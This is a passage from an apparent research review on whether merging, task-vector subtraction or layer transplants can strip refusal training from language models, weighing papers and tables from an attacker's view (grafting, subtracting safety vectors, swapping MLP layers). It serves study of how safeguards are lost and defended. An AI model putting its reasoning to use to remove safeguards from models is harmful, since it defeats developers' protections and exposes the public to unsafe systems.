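The worry that merging damages safety predates this sweep. The usual reference is *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), which claims that popular merging methods pass on a parent model's misalignment along with its expertise. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues add synthetic safety examples to the data that guide the merge, so that safety becomes one of the skills to preserve.

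Later papers sometimes credit the paper by Hammoud's team with a broader finding. In *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) write that it found merged models to be highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe". In the next sentence they give its central conclusion as a single misaligned expert dominating the merged model. Only the second, narrower claim matches the subtitle of the Hammoud paper. Roy and colleagues also credit Hammoud's team with a method called MergeAlign, which comes from another paper, so their summary is not a reliable guide to the original. The narrower claim is the relevant one for grafts anyway, since a graft deliberately includes a bad model, but it doesn't specify how much of the bad model is needed to make the merged model unsafe.

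Other studies report that merging models can protect safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) addresses the erosion of a chat model's safeguards when it is fine-tuned for a new task. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning limits this loss of safety and improves performance on the task, with no additional safety data.

This looks like the opposite of the ToxiGen result, since both studies blend a safer model with a less safe relative. The difference lies in where the two relatives parted. If τ_task is the change made by the later fine-tuning, the repaired model is

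λθ_safe + (1 − λ)(θ_safe + τ_task) = θ_safe + (1 − λ)τ_task

Both parents descend from the safeguarded model, so the blend keeps all of the original safety training and only part of the changes that damaged it. Blending with the base model instead removes part of everything that fine-tuning added, including the safety training. Success in the first case is therefore weak evidence about the second. That evidence would apply more directly to an attacker whose donor is a fine-tuned descendant of the recipient, whether the donor's safeguards were lost by accident or removed on purpose.

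The same caution applies to the largest comparison of merging methods for this purpose. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) wanted models that are helpful, honest and harmless at once. They took two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and trained five specialists from each on human or AI preferences between pairs of answers. For example, one specialist learned from data about helpfulness and another from data about harmlessness. They then merged each model's five specialists in thirteen ways, including their own new method, RESM, and compared the results with single models trained on a mixture of the data.

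RESM raised Llama's harmlessness score from 59.1 to 79.6, entirely because the merged model refused fewer harmless requests. The score is the average of two tests. On OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal (declining harmless requests that only look harmful), the score rose from the original model's 27.0 to 69.3. On Salad-Bench, which tests safety, it fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. With Mistral, both scores rose, from 74.7 to 80.3 on OR-Bench and from 78.1 to 84.3 on Salad-Bench.

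Across all thirteen methods, Salad-Bench scores stayed between 88.0 and 92.2 for Llama and between 80.1 and 84.4 for Mistral. This is good evidence that merging safe relatives leaves them roughly as safe as before, and it counts against the broad reading of Hammoud and colleagues. But every parent began as a chat model with safety training, so none of these merges included an undefended relative.

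*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) introduced MergeAlign for specialist versions of Llama 3 in medicine and finance. The method interpolates between two weight differences, one from learning the domain and one from alignment training. The resulting models were substantially safer than the specialists and lost little or none of their expertise, which suggests that slightly diluting safety training does not immediately erase its effect. However, making an unsafe specialist safer is a less demanding test than keeping a safeguard intact. A merged model can be much safer than its undefended parent and still answer many requests that its safeguarded parent would refuse.

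### Refusal can survive an equal blend

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, measured refusal directly. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. One copy, the grader, learned to sort medical prompts into four levels of harmfulness using the CARES dataset. The other, the refuser, learned to decline harmful requests, even when they were written as jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). They then merged the two copies, weighting them equally.

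Each merge blends the refuser and the grader equally. The refuser declined 88.0% of jailbreak prompts, while the grader declined only 0.8%, presumably because it had learned to answer with a harm level instead. The grader can therefore stand in for the undefended relative.

The researchers used four merging rules: a plain average, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. TIES discards the smallest weight changes, finds whether the remaining changes to each weight mostly raise or lower it, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE-TIES first drops changes at random. In a second run, the researchers trained the refuser on about 9,000 examples instead of about 262,000, matching the size of the grader's dataset. The table shows the percentages of prompts graded correctly and jailbreaks refused in each run.

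| Model | Graded correctly, full data | Refused, full data | Graded correctly, reduced data | Refused, reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

With the full data, every merged model refused more than 80% of the jailbreaks, even though half its weight came from a model that refused almost none. The merged models still answered between 73% and 81% of harmless prompts, compared with 74% for the refuser, so they were not simply refusing everything. However, they almost entirely lost the ability to grade harm.

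Choudhary and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the size of the weight changes. In every layer, refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as grading had. The two changes were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0.011, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one), so they did not directly cancel each other. If τ_r is the refusal change and τ_g the grading change, the plain average is

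θ₀ + ½τ_r + ½τ_g

where θ₀ is the original chat model. The average halves both, but the small grading change now has to work in a network that a much larger change has disturbed. Under TIES the larger change has a further advantage, since refusal won 73.5% of the disagreements over direction.

The run with less data partly supports this account. It shrank the refusal change and left refusal more vulnerable, with the plain average declining 58.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 77.0% for the refuser. But the smaller dataset also produced a weaker refuser, so size and strength changed together. The grader's skill also did not recover under three of the four rules, so size cannot be the full explanation. Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the changes to equal size before merging, which would separate the effects of size and strength, but they leave this to future work.

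The team also searched for the smallest set of attention heads that would keep performance on each skill within 3 points. The grader needed 76 of the model's 104 heads and the refuser 63, with 46 in common. Every merge kept about half or more of the heads that grading depended on, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. Under DARE-TIES, only 5 of the 17 heads that the refuser alone needed were still necessary, yet refusal stayed at 85.3%, so it could evidently rely on fewer heads than before.

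The merged models may have lost the habit of replying with a harm level rather than the ability to recognize harm, and they might still distinguish mild requests from severe ones internally. The original chat model graded only 0.3% of prompts correctly, while random guessing among four levels would get about 25%. A score that far below chance must mostly reflect answers that were not in the expected form. ToxiGen has the same problem if the sweep used the yes-or-no version. Both tests require a narrow kind of answer, which blending seems to disrupt easily. Refusal is a broader habit and may be harder to disrupt, which would reconcile the two studies.

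The evidence for that reconciliation comes from one model with 1 billion parameters and one pair of fine-tuned copies. The refuser had also been trained unusually intensively for a single behaviour. In a commercial chat model, refusal training is one part of a much larger change, and its share could be small. In this experiment, θ₀ was also itself a chat model that refused 28.7% of the jailbreaks, so the blend did not start from a refusal rate of zero, whereas a blend with a true base model might.

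### The merging rule and who chooses it

In the results so far, the merging rule also matters a lot when one parent lacks a safeguard. In the run with less data, merging the same two parents gave refusal rates from 29.2% to 69.2%, depending on the rule. No rule was consistently safer. DARE-TIES preserved refusal best in the first run and worst in the second, where the refusal change was smaller and random deletions removed enough of it for some grading ability to return. When all the parents were safe, Yang and colleagues found a much narrower spread in safety but a wide one in over-refusal, with OR-Bench scores for the merged Llama models ranging from 28.3 to 70.0.

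One can also design a rule to protect safety. Roy and colleagues propose AlignMerge, which begins with a safeguarded chat model and looks for the change δ to its weights that minimises

Σ w_k ‖δ − τ_k‖²_G + a‖Pδ‖²_F + b[max(0, A_min − A(θ_safe + δ))]²

The first term keeps the merged model close to the specialists. Here τ_k is the difference between specialist k and the chat model, and w_k is the weight given to that specialist. The subscript G means that distance is weighted more heavily in directions where the model's behaviour is more sensitive. In the paper's two-weight example, a step along the sensitive direction is penalised nine times as much as an equal step along the other. The second term penalises movement in the directions that matter most for alignment. P selects those directions, and F weights them by importance. The third term applies only if an alignment score A falls below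 a chosen minimum. For A, the team uses an index of how cleanly the model's internal representations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The constants a and b set how strict the two penalties are.

Roy and colleagues report that AlignMerge improved alignment in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2, while matching or beating the best specialist on reasoning and following instructions. Removing the second term made the merged models drift much further in the sensitive directions, and removing the third made them fall below the minimum alignment score more often. Because the method is designed to combine specialists around a safeguarded model, these results are stronger evidence about preventing accidental loss of safety than about withstanding a hostile donor.

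This rule also protects only people who choose to use it. Someone who merges models for ordinary purposes has a reason to keep the safeguards and can adopt such a rule, but an attacker chooses the donor, the weighting and the rule, and can discard any blend that still refuses. The average result of ordinary merges is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, especially since Choudhary and colleagues tried only equal weights. None of these studies measured refusals of dangerous requests at a series of points between a chat model and its base model, though the ToxiGen sweep comes closest.

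## Can safety training be subtracted as a vector?

Blending a chat model with its base model weakens everything that fine-tuning added, including skills and refusals. Subtracting a safety vector could in principle be more selective. If the vector contained only the change that taught the model to refuse, subtracting it might leave the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers mostly compute safety vectors to add them to models that have lost their safeguards, so much of the evidence on whether safety can be separated from skill comes from repair work.

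### What negation has removed

Negation means subtracting a task vector from a model to weaken the behaviour taught by the fine-tuning that produced the vector. Ilharco and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 Large less toxic with little increase in perplexity (see the first section). They derived the vector from a copy that fine-tuning had made far more toxic, raising its share of toxic outputs to 57%.

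Perplexity rose by only 0.5 partly because of how the team chose the coefficient. They tried values from 0 to 1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original model's. How much toxicity they could remove within that limit depended on the size of the model. The share of toxic outputs fell by five sixths in GPT-2 Large, but only from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small.

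The team also used negation to make CLIP forget eight image-recognition tasks, such as reading traffic signs. They used ImageNet to measure the loss of other abilities, and chose the largest coefficient that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The table gives the results for the largest CLIP model, in percent. Gradient ascent means training the model to get the unwanted tasks wrong.

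| Method | Average accuracy on the unwanted tasks | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Negated task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Negation was far more selective than gradient ascent, which wrecked the model, but its effect varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on scene recognition. The scene pictures resemble those in ImageNet, the task to be kept, so the team suspected that overlap between the two tasks explained the smaller drop. Removing the overlapping categories from ImageNet barely changed the result.

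A more consistent pattern was that subtraction reduced accuracy most on the tasks where fine-tuning had raised it most. Ilharco and colleagues conclude that subtraction works less well when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly, because further fine-tuning then reveals little about which weights matter.

If a chat model already refuses most harmful requests, training it to refuse slightly more would probably give a poor vector to subtract. A vector computed from a checkpoint that predates the safety training avoids this problem because it covers the whole change from answering to refusing. But that checkpoint may differ from the chat model in much more than refusal.

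### A model with two numbers

Suppose that a model consisted of only two numbers, the first for its skill and the second for its tendency to refuse. The base model is (1, 0). An older relative with safety training is (1, 2), and a newer safeguarded model is (3, 2). The older pair gives the safety vector:

(1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2)

Subtracting this vector from the newer model gives

(3, 2) − (0, 2) = (3, 0)

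The result has all of the newer model's skill and none of its refusal, a combination that neither the base model nor the older relative has. Subtracting the whole difference between the newer model and the base model would only give back the base model, since (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0).

The clean result requires that safety training changed only refusal. If it also made the older relative somewhat more skilled, at (1.5, 2), the vector is (0.5, 2) and the graft is (2.5, 0). An attacker might accept that loss. But if the older relative learned most of its skill in the same training and ended up at (2.5, 2), the vector is (1.5, 2) and the graft is (1.5, 0), barely better than the base model. Instruction-following is probably the skill most at risk, because developers teach it to chat models along with refusal. The graft is therefore useful only if the safety vector can be separated from instruction-following.

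The vector must also match the recipient's safety training. Suppose a third number represents another part of the network that can cause refusal, and the newer model's safety training changed this number instead of the second. The newer model is then (3, 0, 2). Subtracting the older safety vector, (0, 2, 0), gives (3, −2, 2), which leaves the original refusal in place and changes the second number unnecessarily.

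Real safety vectors would presumably match partly. If two of them have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, subtracting the older one from a model trained with the newer one leaves a weight change of relative length

√(2 − 2c)

When the similarity c is 1, subtraction removes the whole safety-training change. At c = 0.9, 45% of its length remains, and at c = 0.5 the remaining change is as long as the original. Below 0.5, subtracting at full strength moves the weights further from where they were before safety training. Length is only a rough guide to whether the model still refuses, since refusal might fail well before the whole change is gone, or survive when little of it remains.

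Ilharco and colleagues measured the similarity between task vectors for CLIP's image tasks. Vectors for different tasks were usually nearly perpendicular, and the most similar ones came from related tasks, such as reading printed house numbers and reading handwritten digits. Vectors from two rounds of refusal training should therefore be more similar than vectors from two unrelated tasks, but we can't tell from these measurements whether they would be similar enough for subtraction to work.

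The two-number graft is also what Ilharco and colleagues call a task analogy, in which "A is to B as C is to D". The base model is to its safety-tuned relative as an unknown, unsafeguarded model is to the newer release. Ilharco and colleagues had some success testing analogies on harmless tasks. One version of CLIP failed to label any pictures of queens correctly. After they combined vectors learned from pictures of kings, men and women, it labelled 42% correctly, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only one point. In another test, they transferred the ability to judge the sentiment of reviews from one website to another. For a medium-sized text model, the analogy raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.8% to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% reached by fine-tuning on labelled Amazon reviews. So vector arithmetic can supply a missing change when the relationships are parallel, but these tests don't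 show whether two generations of safety training are parallel in this sense.

### What a safety vector contains

Researchers compute safety vectors in different ways, and the choice affects what else the vector contains. *LSSF* (2026), a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, defines the vector as the safety-aligned model minus the unsafe base model. With publicly released checkpoints, this usually means the chat model minus the base model, which is (2, 2) in the example above. That vector also includes conversation, instruction-following and whatever else the developer taught after pretraining. Subtracting a checkpoint saved just before safety training would give a cleaner vector, but *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* notes that a checkpoint from before alignment is not always publicly available.

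*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), which introduced a repair method called RESTA, computes a safety vector by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful data and subtracting the resulting harmful copy from the original. Both models have had the same conversational training, so most of it cancels out. However, the vector reflects how a brief attack disables refusal, which may not be the reverse of how the developer trained the model to refuse. *LSSF* notes that breaking a safeguard is much easier than building one and takes only a small amount of toxic data. A short attack may therefore alter only part of what safety training put in place.

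With either definition, subtracting the whole vector from the aligned model in the pair returns the other model, which is the base model or the harmful copy. Subtraction can produce a new model only if one subtracts part of the vector or subtracts it from a different relative. Using a different relative raises the problem of matching safety training.

*LSSF* also claims that the safety component is low-rank. A weight change is low-rank if a few patterns, each spread across the rows and columns of a matrix, can reproduce it. If the claim is right, safety may occupy a small and identifiable part of the difference between two models, which would make it easier to separate. But a low-rank change can still affect many behaviours. To show that the component is separable, researchers would have to remove it and check what else the model lost.

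### Does adding safety back cost skill?

A vector that contained only safety should restore refusals to a fine-tuned model without affecting its new skills. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared several repairs in a way that tests this. They fine-tuned each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, separately on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on biomedical questions (PubMedQA). They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each chosen weight matrix while the original weights stay fixed. The training data were harmless, but the models became more likely to give harmful answers.

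The team then compared their own method with RESTA and with SafeLoRA, among others. SafeLoRA starts from the difference between the chat model and the base model, which it treats as an indication of the direction of safety. It finds layers whose fine-tuning changes depart from that direction and projects the changes back towards it. SafeMERGE uses the same difference only to find those layers. For each one it computes

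C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖ and ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

Here V is the chat model's weight matrix minus the base model's, ΔW is the change made by fine-tuning, and ρ measures how closely ΔW matches its projection CΔW. When a layer's ρ falls below a threshold, SafeMERGE blends that layer's update with the corresponding update from a copy of the chat model given extra safety training. The other layers keep their fine-tuned weights.

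The table shows each model's accuracy on its task and the percentage of its answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts, that a classifier judged harmful.

| Model and test | Original chat model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics accuracy | 22.7 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama, harmful answers | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama, biomedical accuracy | 55.2 | 72.6 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
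| Llama, harmful answers | 5.0 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Qwen, mathematics accuracy | 58.4 | 70.1 | 60.7 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 18.2 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen, biomedical accuracy | 73.6 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 18.2 | 26.0 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 8.5 |

RESTA brought the rate of harmful answers close to the original chat model's in all four cases, but it also reversed between half and nine tenths of the gain in task accuracy. It seems to have undone much of the fine-tuning, including its useful effects. A different strength might have given a better balance, although the team tuned the settings of every method they compared. These results count against the idea that a safety vector computed from a harmful copy contains only safety.

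SafeMERGE kept almost all of the new skill while making the models much safer, so one set of weights can hold both task skill and safe behaviour if the repair is selective. However, SafeMERGE does not simply add one vector to the whole model. Its safe copy had also received additional safety training, which is probably why the repaired Qwen models were safer than the original. The skills were also narrow and learned after the model could already follow instructions. Separating refusal from instruction-following itself may be much harder.

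*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning, medical conversations, programming and the use of software tools, and measured instruction-following on IFEval for one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning lowered that model's score, most of all for the reasoning and medical versions, and averaging with the original chat model brought it back almost to its earlier level. The averaging also restored much of the models' safety.

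Instruction-following and safety were lost together and recovered together. We'd expect this whether they depended on the same weights or different ones, because averaging shrinks every change that fine-tuning made and so should repair both kinds of damage. The experiment therefore can't show whether an attacker could remove safety and keep instruction-following.

### When a safety vector produces the wrong refusals

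Safety may also have parts that a single vector does not capture. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) aims to make chat models more resistant to jailbreaks and less prone to refusing harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer program. It computes two weight changes, called patches. One comes from training the model away from harmful answers, and the other from training it towards them, which weakens its tendency to refuse.

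The two patches work against each other, so Zhao and colleagues trim both before combining them. They first discard a random part of each patch to limit damage to the model's general abilities. They then estimate which weights matter most to each patch, and give priority to those that are important for safety but not for reducing false refusals. Finally, they rescale the remaining changes and add them to the original model.

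The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent. The jailbreak figures are averages over four kinds of attack, using harmful requests absent from the repair methods' training data. The harmless prompts come from the XSTest benchmark, and general ability is an average over tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused | General ability |
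|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 21.0 | 8.0 | 40.4 |
| Trained away from harmful answers only | 10.0 | 35.2 | 39.0 |
| RESTA variant | 35.5 | 66.3 | 39.4 |
| Both patches (SafePatching) | 7.5 | 3.3 | 40.4 |

Adding the RESTA safety vector made the model refuse more harmless prompts, two thirds of them in all, and made jailbreaks more successful. This may be partly because the model still had its safeguards, whereas repair methods are mainly meant for models that have lost them. Even so, the vector clearly did not act as a simple control for how often the model refuses harmful requests. Subtracting such a vector might remove refusals of harmless prompts while leaving many refusals of harmful ones.

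SafePatching is more encouraging about separating these behaviours. One of its patches came from training that removes safeguards, yet the final model kept its general ability and refused fewer harmless prompts than before. Of these repair experiments, it is the closest to subtracting safety. But the method added a safety patch at the same time, so the results in the table cannot show what the other patch would do alone. Both patches also came from the model that received them, so the experiment did not test whether a vector from one relative would match the safety training of another.

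### Does the evidence show that subtraction removes safety training?

Song and Zheng state in their March 2026 survey that subtracting the alignment vector from a safety-tuned model can recover an unaligned variant. They cite only Ilharco and colleagues, who never tried to remove safety training. The negation experiments in that paper used CLIP and GPT-2, pretrained models without refusal training, and removed either image-recognition abilities or a tendency to write toxic text.

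The survey's claim is true in the narrow sense that subtracting everything fine-tuning added returns the unaligned base model, which gives an attacker nothing new. The more worrying claim is that subtraction could remove a capable model's refusals while leaving its other abilities intact. The cited experiments show that negation can be selective, which makes this claim plausible, but they don't test it.

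The survey's discussion of bias also gives a reason for caution. It first says that negation can remove unwanted behaviour without harming a model's core language abilities, but later says that aggressive removal frequently harms fluency and performance, and that biases can be entangled with legitimate abilities. Refusal could be entangled in the same way, since a model needs much of the same understanding to recognise a dangerous request as it does to give a useful answer.

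Other results make at least partial success likely. As the second section described, weight differences from one version of Llama carried instruction-following to another, so refusal may transfer too. Blending a chat model with its base model is also a form of subtraction. In the Gemma experiment, it lowered the score on a toxicity test while leaving most other skills intact at first, though the doubts about that test apply here too. I would expect subtraction from a well-matched relative to weaken refusal, but it is unclear how much skill would survive.

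### What happens when the coefficient is too large

In the two-number model, a larger coefficient can make up for a poorly matched vector, with some further loss of skill. Suppose an older safety vector, (0.5, 1), contains only half of the newer model's refusal. Subtracting it once from (3, 2) leaves (2.5, 1). Subtracting it twice leaves (2, 0), which removes the remaining refusal and another 0.5 of skill.

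A real network can fail much more abruptly, because its weights depend on one another. In one test, a model's IFEval score fell from 75.4% with a coefficient of 1.1 to 10.3% with a coefficient of 2.0. IFEval measures instruction-following, not refusal, but a model that has lost most of its ability to follow instructions is of little use to an attacker, even if it no longer refuses.

A small step beyond full strength can strengthen the desired behaviour, as in work Song and Zheng describe that moved somewhat past an aligned model in the direction of its alignment training. But the useful range is limited. When Ilharco and colleagues increased the coefficient in their forgetting experiments, accuracy on the unwanted task at first fell faster than accuracy on ImageNet, so negation was selective over a range of coefficients. With random vectors, the two accuracies fell at closer to the same rate,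 and no such range appeared.

Collapse can also make a failed subtraction look successful. When Ilharco and colleagues used gradient ascent on GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic outputs fell to zero, but perplexity rose above ten billion, which means the model could no longer predict ordinary text. A chat model damaged that badly would probably also stop refusing, because it could no longer write a coherent refusal. A fall in the refusal rate is therefore evidence of a working graft only if the model can still give competent answers.

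## Which parts of the network carry refusal, and do they work when moved?

Blending and subtraction usually change every layer of a model. If refusal depended mainly on a few layers or matrices, someone could replace only those with an undefended relative's and keep the rest of the model, including most of its skills. This would work only if those parts could be identified and the replacement weights still functioned alongside weights with a different training history. Here too, most published experiments add safety instead of removing it.

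### Moving refusal into an undefended model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, built hybrids from two pairs of models, each containing a safety-trained model and an undefended counterpart with the same architecture. The first pair contained an undefended 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and RealSafe-R1, which was safety-trained on about 10,000 openly harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. The second contained Llama-3.1-8B and a relative fine-tuned on safety data.

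For each hybrid, the researchers replaced some of the undefended model's weights with the safety-trained model's. They tested the hybrids on 30 harmful requests from each of three collections (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench). They kept only requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the undefended one had answered, so the intact safety-trained model should refuse about 30 in each set and the undefended one about 0. The researchers read all the answers themselves and counted only explicit refusals. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30.

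| Weights moved | DeepSeek pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Five middle layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

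Moving the MLP weights restored more than half of the refusals on five of the six sets, and on all six it restored at least 2.7 times as many as moving the attention weights. So MLP weights that help a model refuse can still do so alongside attention weights that never had the same safety training.

One possible reason is that undefended models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained simple classifiers to separate the two using the internal states of three base models and of the chat models made from them. The classifiers scored 0.91 to 0.94 on the base models and 0.95 to 0.98 on the chat models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the words of the request scored about 0.84. The transplanted weights may therefore only need to turn an existing signal into a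 refusal.

The MLP weights also carried mistaken refusals. In the DeepSeek pair, the hybrid with all the safety-trained MLP weights refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the attention hybrid refused none. RealSafe-R1 itself had wrongly refused all 30, since the team selected them in the same way as the harmful requests. The transplant preserved about 63% of the correct refusals in TwinPrompt and 37% of the mistaken ones. In the Llama pair, only five harmless TwinPrompt requests were suitable, and the MLP hybrid refused none of them. It refused 3 of 18 harmless requests from SGXSTest.

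The team repeated the tests of the DeepSeek pair with 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless requests. The MLP hybrid refused 61 of the harmful requests and 33 of the harmless ones, while the attention hybrid refused 8 and 2. With this larger sample, the gap between MLP and attention weights is unlikely to be due to chance. But the team again selected requests on which the two models disagreed, so the percentages do not predict how the hybrids would treat harmful requests in general. The team did not run an equivalent test on the Llama pair.

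### How concentrated is refusal?

MLP matrices hold most of a transformer's weights, so the comparison with attention is uneven. In the DeepSeek pair, attention accounts for roughly an eighth of each layer's weights, so the MLP transplant moved about seven times as many weights. It is fairer to compare transplanting all the attention weights with transplanting five complete layers out of 28, which hold somewhat more weights. The five middle layers produced 8, 2 and 11 refusals, compared with 5, 2 and 10 for attention, and both hybrids refused 8 of the 100 harmful requests in the larger test. MLP weights are enough to restore much of the refusal behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter more per weight than attention weights.

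Zong and colleagues then looked for the depth at which refusal is concentrated. They divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search, at each step adding the safety-trained block that produced the most refusals. In all six searches, one for each pair and collection, the first block added was the same, and it was in the middle part of the network.

The same block won six times, but never by more than one refusal. In two searches, blocks tied on refusals, and the researchers broke the tie with a secondary count of other safe answers. In one of those two, no single block produced any refusals. In the larger test, the same block produced 13 refusals out of 100, against 11 for the next best. Its six wins are unlikely to be pure luck, though the three searches within each pair are not independent because they use the same models.

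The pairs also differ in which half of the network had more effect. In the DeepSeek pair, the second half of the layers restored 44 refusals in the larger test, while the first half restored 24. In the Llama pair, nearly all the effect came from the first half. Neither pair has a single small region that carries refusal and works alone, though mid-network MLP layers are a reasonable place to expect refusal-related weights.

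### Why the blocks do not add up

In five of the six searches, adding a safety-trained block lowered the number of refusals at some point, which should not happen if every block contributed independently. The largest drop was in the DeepSeek pair on TwinPrompt, from 24 refusals with six blocks to 19 with all seven. In the Llama pair, adding a seventh block reduced refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4.

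The other declines were only one refusal at a time, which could easily be chance, because the hybrids generated answers with some randomness. The team also tested the block orders from the three DeepSeek searches on 30 harmless requests from OR-Bench. By the last step, all three orders had moved every block and so produced identical models, yet these refused 3, 3 and 6 requests. A search that always keeps the highest count also tends to favour lucky results, which makes a later fall more likely. In the larger test, refusals fell only slightly, from 64 to 61, when the team added the last block.

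The tests of single blocks give better evidence that the blocks interact. In the Llama pair, moving each block alone produced a total of 4 refusals across the three collections, but moving all the blocks together produced 42, so the blocks seem to depend on one another. In the DeepSeek pair, the single-block refusals add up to 89, but moving all the blocks together produced only 63. These blocks seem to overlap, so that several can cause the model to refuse the same request.

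Zong and colleagues suggest that the extent and variety of safety training might explain why single blocks had so little effect in the Llama pair. Instruction tuning is another possible explanation. They describe the safety-trained Llama model as derived from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the undefended model appears to be the plain base model. If so, the transplants carried the effects of conversational training as well as safety training, and one block may not have been enough to produce a refusal in a model that had not been trained to act as an assistant. The DeepSeek pair gives clearer evidence about safety training, but it is only one pair.

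### Carrying safety from English to other languages

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* tested a more practical transplant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B separately on Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, using 70,000 to 80,000 examples per language, and also fine-tuned each original model on 2,000 English safety examples. They then combined each language model with the English safety model, hoping to keep the language skills and gain the safety.

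Their method estimates how important each layer was to each specialist by measuring how far fine-tuning moved the layer relative to its original size, then dividing this by the total for all layers. It takes each layer from the specialist with the clearly larger share, or averages the two versions if the shares are close. Another variant chooses separately for the attention and MLP parts of each layer.

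The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in many languages. Two AI models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, judged the answers. "Fixed swap" is the older method, in which researchers choose the layers by hand.

| Model | Llama, Gemma judge | Llama, Qwen judge | Qwen3, Gemma judge | Qwen3, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 46.0 | 32.6 | 41.4 | 22.2 |
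| Language specialists | 53.9 | 37.8 | 51.9 | 32.3 |
| English safety specialist | 24.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 | 21.6 |
| Fixed swap | 31.5 | 21.2 | 40.0 | 21.5 |
| Automatic swap by layer | 31.4 | 18.7 | 38.1 | 21.5 |
| Automatic swap by part | 31.4 | 19.3 | 39.4 | 21.8 |

Swapping made both families of language specialists safer on average. The Llama models also kept their language skills. With the layer-by-layer method, their average scores on translated tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics nearly matched or slightly exceeded the specialists'.

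The results behind the averages differ widely between languages. As scored by the Gemma judge, the layer-by-layer method reduced the Llama specialist's unsafe answers from 57.9% to 12.8% in Korean, but only from 58.5% to 48.8% in Swahili. In Qwen3, it made no improvement in Swahili. The judges were also least reliable in Swahili. On 50 Swahili answers, the Gemma judge agreed with human annotators 64% of the time and the Qwen judge 70%, compared with 88% and 100% in Korean.

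The researchers found that safety training had changed the middle layers most in Llama's Korean comparison, which is consistent with Zong and colleagues' search results. The pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili, and in Qwen3. All the parent models came from a chat model that already had safeguards, so the study is good evidence that moving layers can strengthen existing safety, but weaker evidence about whether it can create refusal in a model that has none.

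### Does installing refusal tell us how to remove it?

Let R(S) be the share of harmful requests refused by a hybrid that takes a set of parts S from the safety-trained model and everything else from the undefended one. Installing S in the undefended model measures R(S). Replacing S in the safety-trained model, which is what an attacker would do, measures R(everything except S). If the contributions of the parts simply added up, one result would give the other:

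R(everything) − R(everything except S) = R(S)

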